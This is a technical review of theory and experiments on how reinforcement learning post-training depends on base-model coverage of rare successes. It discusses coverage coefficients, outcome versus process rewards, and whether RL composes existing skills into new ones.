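The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and Bansal and colleagues leave open how the largest systems behave. A high score from one of those systems on very hard mathematics doesn't settle this question, even when no earlier system had solved the problems. The score reflects the combined effects of pre-training, mid-training, distillation and reinforcement learning, often with tools and a large amount of computation for each answer. A better base model could explain the whole improvement.

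Outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning unless developers also publish scores for the checkpoint from just before it, tested on the same problems with the same tools, token limits and number of attempts. On hard problems, that testing would take a lot of compute. Ruling out a one-in-a-million success rate on a single problem takes three million failed attempts, or 90 billion tokens at 30,000 tokens per attempt. Checking the logs of the training run would take less compute, and they could show how many attempts at each problem failed before the first success.

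## How often must the base model already succeed?

With an outcome reward, a prompt that the policy solves once in 1,000 rollouts yields a learning signal in about 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts. At one success in a million, the share falls to about 0.0008%. A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, has 128,000 groups. If the success rate stays at one in 1,000, about 1,020 of those groups contain a success. If it stays at one in a million, about one does.

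A larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain a rare success, but the probability grows at most in proportion to the number of rollouts. A group of 1,024 has a 64% chance of containing a success if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a 0.1% chance if it succeeds once in a million.

This arithmetic assumes that the trainer samples responses without any plan and that learning on one prompt doesn't help with another. A trainer might do better by choosing which responses to try more carefully, or by relying on what the policy learns from easier prompts. The theory covers the choice of responses better than it covers learning from other prompts.

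### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined whether cleverer exploration can avoid the cost of rare successes. In their setting, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the base model's. The number β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this objective, π*, multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response:

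C = maximum over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the base model solves a prompt with probability p. The factor for correct responses is then e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β)), which gives the following values.

| Base success rate p | Penalty β | Success rate of π* | Factor for correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 957 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 21,600 |
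| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 998,000 |

The coefficient is therefore close to 1/p, the average number of base-model samples per success, unless the penalty is so strong that even the best policy rarely produces the correct response. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coefficient cannot exceed e^(1/β).

Foster and colleagues count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. Reward queries are the responses that a verifier or human grader scores, while the number of samples is a proxy for computation. GRPO scores every rollout, so its two counts are equal. The counts can differ greatly when scoring takes a lot of time or labor, as with a slow proof checker or a human expert.

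An algorithm can need few reward queries even when coverage is poor. A method that samples from its current policy and scores the results may need about C queries. But Foster and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the training objective and needs only about d²/ε² queries, however small the base model's chance of success. Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the best achievable objective, and d is the number of features that describe a response. This saving depends on assuming that differences in reward are linear in those features. For example, if the reward is an exact weighted sum of ten features, the scores of ten suitably different responses are enough to calculate the weights, and so the reward of every other response, including those nobody has sampled.

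An algorithm that can recognize an excellent response still has to find one, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Foster and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any algorithm that can reach responses only by sampling must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples on the order of the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2).

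The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm may sample from any policy in the class, so it can try to steer towards the hidden response by adjusting the weights. Steering works only if the weights already point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The algorithm can instead sample from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.

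### Fewer scores for the same number of samples

No method can escape this bound in general, so the best remaining goal is an algorithm that needs few reward queries and a number of samples that grows at most polynomially in C. Foster and colleagues constructed one, called SpannerSampling. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes the difference between the two sets of features in each pair. It sends a pair to the verifier only if the direction of that difference is not sufficiently covered by the pairs already scored. In a space of d dimensions this can happen only a limited number of times, so the number of reward queries stays limited even as the algorithm draws more samples.

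The algorithm then fits a linear model of the reward to the scores and uses it to choose more responses by rejection sampling. It draws a response from the base model, keeps it with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and otherwise draws again. Keeping one response takes about C draws. When the scored pairs provide little information about a response's features, the algorithm ignores the estimated reward, because an error in the estimate could fill the sample with worthless responses. It scores the responses it keeps, refits the reward model and repeats the process.

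On a prompt that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, SpannerSampling would still draw on the order of a thousand responses for each good one, but it would score far fewer of them. This is valuable when an expert has to read each response to score it. It matters much less in mathematics with known answers, where generating a solution takes far more computation than comparing its last line with the answer key. Even after training, each response from the policy takes about C samples from the base model. Training a model to produce such responses directly would be a separate step.

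Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that explore only by changing the training objective, such as XPO, which adds a bonus. If a standard computational hardness conjecture holds, no method that draws all its trial responses from policies in the linear class can match SpannerSampling in both reward queries and running time. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because it filters base-model samples, which produces a distribution outside that class.

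Exploring token by token can reduce the computation even more. Suppose that the best policy doubles the base model's probability at each of 200 tokens. The coverage coefficient for the whole response is then 2^200, or about 10^60, whereas the largest ratio at any single token is 2. Foster and colleagues give a multi-turn version of their algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio. It works backwards from the last token and restarts generation from partial responses, although the verifier scores only complete ones. This version also assumes that the best policy is a linear softmax model at every token. In effect, it must be possible to calculate, as a linear function of the features, how much better one next token is than another, given everything that could follow. For a long proof, this amounts to assuming that the features are already enough to identify which half-finished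 arguments are promising.

### From rare successes to a reliable policy

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes algorithms closer to those developers use. In the analysis, each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and the outcome reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. The policy scores each candidate token by ⟨w, φ⟩, the inner product of a trainable weight vector w and a vector φ of fixed features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is like training only the last layer of a language model.

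They also assume that some weight vector of length 1 gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token's, for every prompt and at every position of the correct response. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, the margin γ measures how cleanly a single set of weights can separate right tokens from wrong ones.

For each new prompt, their algorithm first samples a response from the current policy. If the response is wrong, it draws up to m more, each from the base model or uniformly at random with equal chance, and stops at the first success. It updates the weights only on correct responses. Where the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of reward queries needed to bring the error rate down to ε is of order

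(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The term 1/γ² is roughly the number of mistakes that the learner has to correct, and the same count appears in the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification. Correcting a mistake requires a correct response to learn from, and finding one takes about 1/α draws. The remaining 1/(γ²ε) queries come from the prompts that the learner has to see before its error rate is as low as ε. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 110,000 queries for α = 0.001 and about 100 million for α = 0.000001.

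In a real base model, α varies from prompt to prompt. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarize this spread with the likelihood quantile. For a target error ε, this is the largest α such that the base model gives the correct response a probability below α on at most a fraction ε of prompts. For example, the correct response might have probability 0.01 on 90 out of 100 prompts, 10^−6 on seven, and 10^−60 on three.

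| Target error rate | Likelihood quantile | Draws per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 5% | 10^−6 | about a million |
| 1% | 10^−60 | about 10^60 |

A learner that may fail on ten prompts can ignore the hard ones. At a target failure rate of 1%, it must solve at least two of the three prompts on which the base model has practically no chance. The paper proves that the number of reward queries cannot in general be much lower, because for every learner there are problems on which it must grow as one over the likelihood quantile.

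The worst case is a prompt on which the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random. With k possible tokens and a response of N tokens, the correct response then has probability k^−N, so each additional token multiplies the expected number of attempts by k. For 32 possible tokens and a response of 128 tokens, the expected number is about 5 × 10^192. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this a base-model barrier. Policy gradients are efficient within the base model's support, where α shrinks at most polynomially with response length, but may take exponentially long outside it.

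Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier in the worst case. For any pre-training method that sees fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, there is a problem on which the resulting model's likelihood quantile is k^−N. With substantially more examples, stochastic gradient descent with an adaptive step size reaches an error rate of about ε without any reinforcement learning. On such problems, there is therefore almost no range of example counts in which pre-training misses the target error rate but training on outcome rewards could feasibly reach it.

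### When the verifier can check every token

The number of reward queries can grow exponentially because the verifier checks only the complete sequence. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also consider a process reward that is 1 as long as every token so far is correct. The learner can then draw candidates for the first token until the verifier accepts one, keep it, and move on to the second. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with N × k instead of k^N. For the example above, that is 4,096 instead of 5 × 10^192, before including the factor 1/γ² and the logarithms.

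When each token is checked, the requirement on the base model depends on its lowest probability, across positions, of producing the correct next token after a correct beginning. The token-level likelihood quantile summarizes these lowest probabilities across prompts. A base model that gives every correct token a probability of one half produces a correct 128-token response about three times in 10^39 attempts, but with a check after each token it needs only two draws per position on average, or 256 in all.

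The theorem assumes a perfect verifier and a single correct response, so the verifier effectively reveals the answer one token at a time. A real mathematical problem has many valid solutions, and judging whether an unfinished one is on the right track can be as hard as solving the problem. The paper leaves open how to learn such a reward efficiently and how to handle noisy responses.

They illustrated the difference on an artificial task, again with 32 tokens and responses of length 128. The prompts fall into 32 tight clusters. A fixed random matrix determines the first token from the prompt, and every later token also depends on the one before it through a second random matrix. They trained a linear base model on correct responses for 1,000 steps, then continued for 4,000 steps with on-policy policy gradients, using either outcome or process rewards.

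At the centres of four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. The average success rate on these four stayed at zero throughout the run under outcome rewards but rose under process rewards. Error on fresh test prompts levelled off under outcome rewards and kept falling under process rewards. Prompts for which the base model gave the correct response a larger initial probability improved under outcome rewards too.

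With batches of 1,024, the run produced about 4.1 million rollouts, or 128,000 per cluster, far too few to find a response that appears less than once in 10^12 attempts. A probability of 10^−12 over 128 tokens corresponds to a typical probability of 81% per token, so a model can get most tokens right and still have no realistic chance of producing a fully correct response. Intermediate checks help most in that situation.

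Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in a real model, using 64 completions for each MATH500 problem. Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model over much of the range, but at low target error rates both quantiles were zero. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it closely. A problem with no success in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence, which is easily high enough for reinforcement learning to work. The quantiles also don't show whether both models failed on the same problems.

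### Why a lower loss need not mean better coverage

If so much depends on coverage, it matters whether pre-training provides it. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this can be a poor guide. They define a coverage profile, which is the probability that a response drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution:

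Cov_N = P[π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N]

The profile measures what share of responses the model neglects, so a low value is good. Unlike the coverage coefficient, it can't become enormous because of a single neglected response. The paper proves that the profile determines, up to constants, how well best-of-N sampling works. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. According to the paper, researchers believe coverage is necessary for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, but they understand its role there less well.

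Cross-entropy is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Because it is an average, a model can have a lower loss and still cover fewer responses. Suppose model A matches the data on 90% of responses but makes the other 10% a million times too rare. Its average log-ratio is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) = 1.38. Model B makes every response ten times too rare and puts the remaining probability on nonsense, which gives an average of ln(10) = 2.30. Model A has the lower loss, but with N = 1,000 it fails to cover 10% of responses, while B covers them all. B is therefore the better starting point for a developer who plans to reinforce rare successes.

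The two measures can diverge widely in extreme cases. If one response in 10,000 has a certain form, a sample of 1,000 training examples will contain no responses of that form about 90% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies then assigns that form zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite even though it misses only 0.01% of responses.

The problem gets worse as responses get longer. A low loss guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N is at most the KL divergence between data and model divided by ln(N/e). But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, 1,000-token responses have a total divergence of 10, and guaranteeing through this bound that at most a tenth of responses are uncovered would require about 10^44 samples.

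Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training often does much better than this. For linear models with few parameters, the bound on Cov_N depends only logarithmically on response length, and it improves as N grows. Because the loss is logarithmic, each training example that the model makes N times too rare lowers its log-likelihood by ln(N) relative to the true distribution. A model with many such examples would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so it can't be the best-fitting model. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not get worse. Within a single run, the divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse, and for large N coverage predicted pass@N better.

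The optimizer affects these results. In the linear model, a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can lose the advantage on long responses, because the size of the gradient varies so much between prompts that no single step size works for all of them. Dividing each gradient by its norm restores the advantage.

These results concern coverage of the training data. The main theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, and applying it to a later task also requires that the data already contain good responses to that task. If a tenth of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, a model that covers the data well will also produce correct responses at a usable rate, but the theorem gives no such guarantee if none are correct.

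### Can success on one problem help with another?

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it might learn enough from the problems it can solve to start solving others it has never solved. In the linear model, one can calculate when this happens.

Take two prompts, A and B, each with a choice between a correct and a wrong token. Let Δ_A be the features of A's correct token minus those of its wrong token, and define Δ_B in the same way. The log-odds of the correct choice on B are ⟨w, Δ_B⟩. A rewarded success on A changes the weights by η(1 − p_A)Δ_A, where η is the step size and p_A is the current probability of the correct token. The log-odds on B therefore change by

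η(1 − p_A) ⟨Δ_A, Δ_B⟩.

If the inner product is positive, success on A makes B easier, even though the policy has never solved B. If it is zero, B's difficulty doesn't change, and if it is negative, B becomes harder.

The effect can be large when a long problem repeats the steps of a short one. The policy in the earlier example, which gets each step right half the time, solves a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts and a two-step problem in 25% of attempts. Training on the two-step problem alone might raise its reliability per step to 99%. If that improvement carried over fully, the policy would solve the twenty-step problem 82% of the time without ever having been rewarded for solving it.

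The theorems allow for this. The positive results of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu guarantee success on prompts where the sampling policy gives the correct response a probability of at least α, but they do not imply failure on other prompts. Their negative results show that no algorithm can be efficient on every problem that satisfies the assumptions, so an algorithm could still be efficient on a particular problem. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues involves only one prompt, so its setting excludes any help from other prompts.

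Even under the margin assumption, learning some prompts may not help with others. With γ = 0.1, a single weight vector of length 1 can satisfy the assumption for 100 choices whose feature differences are all perpendicular to one another, by giving each a weight of 0.1. Because the differences are perpendicular, mastering 99 of the choices doesn't help the learner with the hundredth. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that perpendicular examples like these establish the corresponding bound for supervised learning. At the other extreme, if every prompt depended on one common direction, γ could be close to 1 and the learner would need only a few successes to master them all.

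Their artificial task is close to the least favourable case for transfer between clusters. The 32 cluster centres are perpendicular, so the weights that connect a prompt to its tokens are almost entirely separate for each cluster. Only the weights that describe how one token influences the next are shared. It is therefore unsurprising that the four hardest clusters gained nothing from the other 28, and this result is weak evidence about mathematics problems that share lemmas and methods.

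For training that samples only from the current policy, as GRPO does, the guarantee is much weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that if the base model's average success rate is 30%, basic policy-gradient training makes the policy almost certain to succeed on nearly 30% of prompts. This alone doesn't guarantee that the average success rate will rise, since the same average could become concentrated on fewer prompts. Training clearly does better than this bound in practice, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu expect that a sharper analysis could at least improve the rate of convergence.

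All three papers derive their main results on reinforcement learning or gradient descent for linear models over fixed features. Training a whole network also changes the features, so two problems that initially had nothing in common may come to share a representation. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models resembles the fixed-feature case, but they consider the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

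Qu's experiment with two string operations suggests how much prompts can help one another when they rely on the same skills. The Gemma model went from rare successes on a handful of training prompts to solving nearly half of the held-out problems. On most individual prompts, a success would have taken a very long time to appear, but training needed only a few successes somewhere in the set.

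## Can training build new skills from old ones?

If training raises a policy's reliability from 50% to 95% per step, its chance of completing a twenty-step solution rises from about one in a million to 36%. Each step has become less than twice as reliable, but the complete solution is about 376,000 times as likely. Sharpening the parts can therefore bring a whole solution within reach, provided that the model attempts the right steps in the first place. For a solution of n steps,

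P(success) = q × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where q is the probability that the model sets out on a correct sequence of steps, and each p is the probability that it carries out one step correctly, given that the earlier steps were right. Experiments on invented tasks can separate these factors, because the researchers know which steps the model has practised and which combinations it has never seen.

### When more reliable steps are enough

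*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving a model's accuracy on single steps. In the paper's example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it succeeds in 17% of attempts.

In an experiment testing this idea, models received rewards only for single operations and then had to solve problems with several in a row. The problems came from four algebraic systems in unfamiliar notation. In one system, the model combines three-letter codes by adding the letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 3,200 single-operation examples from each system. The test consisted of 800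 expressions with two to five operations.

Wang and colleagues classed a problem as out of reach if a model failed it 128 times in a row, and as feasible if the model solved it in at least 12.5% of attempts. Training moved 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems into the feasible class, and the trained models solved those problems about 60% of the time on average. If the steps of a five-operation problem succeed independently, a 60% success rate requires each step to succeed about 90% of the time.

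A limit of 128 attempts is low for a claim about new abilities. In the example with five steps at 30% each, the chance of at least one success is only 27% in 128 attempts, but 92% in 1,024. The base model may therefore have been able to solve many of the problems that it solved only after training, if given as many attempts as Yue and colleagues used.

The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also correlated with its accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This fits the multiplicative account, but it doesn't establish that reliable steps are all a model needs. If a model chose the right sequence of steps only half the time, every whole-problem score would be half the product of the step scores, and the correlation would still be perfect. In these problems, the probability of choosing the right sequence, q, was probably high from the start, because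 the expression itself shows which operations to perform.

Training on single steps improved the Llama and Gemma models most on operations they had been bad at, but it also made them noticeably worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models declined much less. If a step's reliability falls from 95% to 50%, the success rate of every chain containing it falls by almost half.

### Rewarding combinations

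In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had the component skills but rarely combined them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, such as one that removes adjacent duplicate letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw a function's definition and worked out its output on sample strings. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. After that, the model had to produce the output from the function's name alone.

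The second stage used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string. One copy of the model trained on single functions (Level 1), another on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)) (Level 2), and a third on a mixture of the two. The researchers split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one and tested on combinations from the other. The tests had 256 problems at each level from Level 1 to Level 8, so many required much deeper nesting than the training problems. A fourth copy trained on Level 2 problems with repeated rejection fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

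| Second-stage training | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | below 25% | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training a model with reinforcement learning on problems that nested up to two functions raised its accuracy on problems that nested four from 1% to about 15%.

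The model trained on single functions was about 90% accurate on them. If it were equally accurate at each step of a composition, it should have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the pairs and 0.9³ = 73% of the triples. It scored far lower, so single-step errors don't fully explain its failures. Longer intermediate strings may account for part of the gap, since several functions double a string or add characters to it.

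The wrong answers point to q. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to the three-function problems. For the starting model, the model trained on single functions and the rejection-tuned model, over half of the failures ignored the nesting, and over 35% misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and 55% of the failures were mistakes within a single function.

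Part of this change may come from the model recovering an ability it had before the experiment. It had seen a great deal of nested code in pre-training. The first stage of the experiment then trained it on more than 100,000 prompts that each contained one function, which could have created a habit of answering as if there were only one. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a model use functions in combinations it has never seen, but it doesn't show that combining functions in general was new to the model.

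Pass@k results were similar. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, just as base models do on mathematics benchmarks. On five nested functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Training therefore made many of these problems solvable within a number of attempts that had been too small before. The starting model might still catch up with more attempts. For example, if two models had success rates of 1% and 0.01% per attempt, the gap between them would grow from one point at one attempt to 62 points at 100, yet both would almost certainly succeed within 100,000.

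The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only on the string task. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included pairs. With four numbers, only the model whose training included pairs scored clearly above zero, at about 6%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the Countdown basics failed completely.

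Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model needs the basic skills first and that the training problems must reward combining them. They acknowledge that string puzzles may not represent mathematics or programming well, because skills in those fields are less clearly separated.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found that models needed combined practice, but on a different task: updating data structures such as arrays and search trees. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO on single operations, and another for the same number of steps on sequences in which each operation acts on the result of the one before. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and the tests went up to length 30. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while training on single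 operations usually improved those operations but did little for sequences.

The gap was widest when the model had to build several partial results separately and then merge them. Every version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was almost perfect at the individual operations, so there was little room to improve on those. Even so, the version trained on single operations fell quickly to near-zero accuracy on the whole task as problems grew longer. The version trained on whole tasks also got worse with length, but it did substantially better.

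He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. If ε is the model's average error rate on practice exercises, its failure rate on a chain of T steps is at most C × ε. The factor C measures how much more often a situation arises in chains than in practice, and it is at least T when the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. Suppose every chain contains one situation that makes up one in 1,000 practice exercises. A model that always got that situation wrong, but made no other mistakes, would have an error rate of 0.1% in practice and fail every chain. Transfer in the other direction is easier, because a model that completes whole chains must also get their first steps right.

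This result limits how far one can generalize from Wang and colleagues, whose models did improve on chains after practising single steps. The two experiments differ in their tasks and in how reliable the steps were beforehand, so they don't show exactly when such practice is enough. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned a model on three-step solutions covering every function, then left eight functions, a third of the total, out of reinforcement learning. Adding these functions back as isolated exercises didn't help much with deeper combinations, but adding them back within multi-step problems did.

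### Shortcuts in a known grammar

With a large pretrained model, nobody can be sure which combinations it has already seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pre-training a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. The grammar has 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more short strings. Among its rules are

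a → qs, q → nd, s → iq.

A contraction applies a rule backwards. The model can use three contractions to reduce the word ndiq to qiq, then to qs and finally to the symbol a. Pre-training used random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, the model then received a word and earned a reward if its written steps had the right format, followed on from one another and ended in the right symbol. The verifier did not check whether each rewrite obeyed the grammar.

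Because the researchers know every rule, they can classify each rewrite afterwards. A macro contraction performs successive contractions in one step, as when the model rewrites qiq as a. A parallel contraction performs independent contractions in one step, as when the model rewrites ndiq as qs. Any other departure from the rules is spurious.

Difficulty depends on a limit of 256 tokens per response. At Level 1, the shortest solution by single contractions fits within the limit. At each further level, the shortest such solution needs one more contraction than would fit. The researchers sampled the pretrained model repeatedly on 16 held-out problems per level.

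| Level | Contractions beyond the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on problems from Levels 1 to 3. In its early successful solutions, most rewrites were single contractions. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single ones around iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most macro contractions reused patterns from earlier checkpoints, so the model had acquired shortcuts that it applied to new problems.

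The successes at Levels 2 and 3 suggest that these shortcuts came from the pretrained model. A solution by single contractions can't fit within the limit at those levels, so the pretrained model must already have written shortcuts of some kind, valid or spurious, on rare occasions. Training sampled four rollouts per prompt, or at least 20,000 before macro contractions began to spread, so it could have found rare shortcuts on easier problems, reinforced them and carried them over to harder ones.

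#### Why rejection fine-tuning fell behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning with the same prompts and reward. The model improved faster at first than it did with GRPO but then levelled off, while the GRPO-trained model kept improving. Like GRPO, rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them were spurious.

The explanation they offer concerns failed rollouts. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a prompt succeed, and that a certain kind of rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The direction in which GRPO pushes that kind of rewrite depends on the sign of

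k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If two of four rollouts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the expression is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on all of both successes, including the spurious rewrite.

GRPO has the same goal as rejection fine-tuning, even though it also learns from failed rollouts. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited fresh samples, the first small update of rejection fine-tuning points in the same direction as the policy gradient. The two methods' results differ because real training makes many updates from small samples, in which a harmful habit can easily appear alongside a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues also found a large advantage for reinforcement learning, but the evidence comes from two implementations on artificial tasks, and Abdulsalam and colleagues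 note that rejection methods are sometimes competitive elsewhere.

#### What pre-training had to supply

Valid shortcuts emerged only after suitable pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions over expansions. When the preference was weak, macro and parallel contractions never became established. A stronger preference made contractions more common overall and also made them follow one another more often. To separate these effects, the researchers prepared a dataset with the same overall share of contractions as a successful one but fewer in a row. The model trained on it had practised individual contractions just as often but had seen fewer of the sequences that a macro contraction compresses, and it developed few shortcuts.

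#### What the token limit does to the claim

The pretrained model reduced none of the words at Levels 4 and 5 within the 256-token limit, but with more room it might have solved some of them one contraction at a time. A direct test would raise the limit to 512 tokens, the sequence length used in pre-training. The 256-token limit isn't the only obstacle, though, because the model also failed six of the 16 problems whose step-by-step solutions did fit.

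The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that training taught the model a shorter procedure for problems of a familiar kind. Shorter procedures can still make longer problems solvable, even without a strict limit. If each step is 95% reliable, halving the number of steps from twenty to ten raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%.

The paper is also inconsistent about the model's input. Its main text describes the prompt as the word alone, but according to its appendix, the model also received the target symbol. If it did, it could sometimes jump straight to the target, and the researchers would count the jump as a valid macro contraction. Such jumps probably don't explain most of the result, because the model frequently reused the same patterns.

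#### The same test with a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers within 128 tokens. The researchers checked every step the model wrote.

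Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within the token limit, but few of the longer ones, with 1,024 attempts per circuit. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four levels beyond the limit. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut and no invalid step. The token limit again qualifies the result, because with more tokens the starting model might have solved some of the longer circuits one gate at a time.

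The kinds of shortcut are the stronger evidence. In the table, X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, and ⊕ is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true.

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in held-out circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y ⊕ NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

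Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorizing strings. The model also extended the method to the third shortcut, which training had never required. The first three shortcuts rely on the expression in brackets having a constant value. The model never used the fourth, which relies on a different principle called absorption. The model therefore generalized beyond its training problems, but only to a closely related case. Even that case may not be new, since Qwen's pre-training included ordinary Boolean algebra and the arbitrary tokens hid only the names of the gates.

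### When mastering the parts is not enough

Yuan and colleagues say that having the basic skills is enough for reinforcement learning to unlock combinations of them. Qu's experiment with two string operations is a counterexample. Qu places each model-task pair on two axes, effective support for complete solutions and primitive coverage. Primitive coverage is the success rate on the least reliable step when each step is tested separately.

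If the base model often succeeds at both the individual steps and the full task, training has correct solutions to amplify, and most of the gain should appear at small k (few attempts per problem). If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the difficulty is combining the steps, and the outcome depends on whether the model ever succeeds during training. If the model rarely succeeds at either, it probably lacks some of the skills and may need more supervised training first. If it often solves the full task but fails the supposed steps, the researcher seems to have divided the task wrongly or tested the steps badly.

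Qu tried several amounts of preparation on three small models, with the same 150 GRPO updates afterwards. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only, plus 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.005 → 0.399 | 0.001 → 0.234 |
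| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.046 → 0.311 | 0.548 → 0.979 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.192 → 0.868 | 0.960 → 0.989 |

Like Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B had mastered both operations but learned nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen combined examples. Gemma, which had early successes on 6 of the 2,000 training prompts, was the only exception. With 100 combined examples, every model that had practised both operations improved, while every model that had practised only F remained at zero. Practising the operations separately therefore seems to have made the combined examples more useful, although it didn't replace them.

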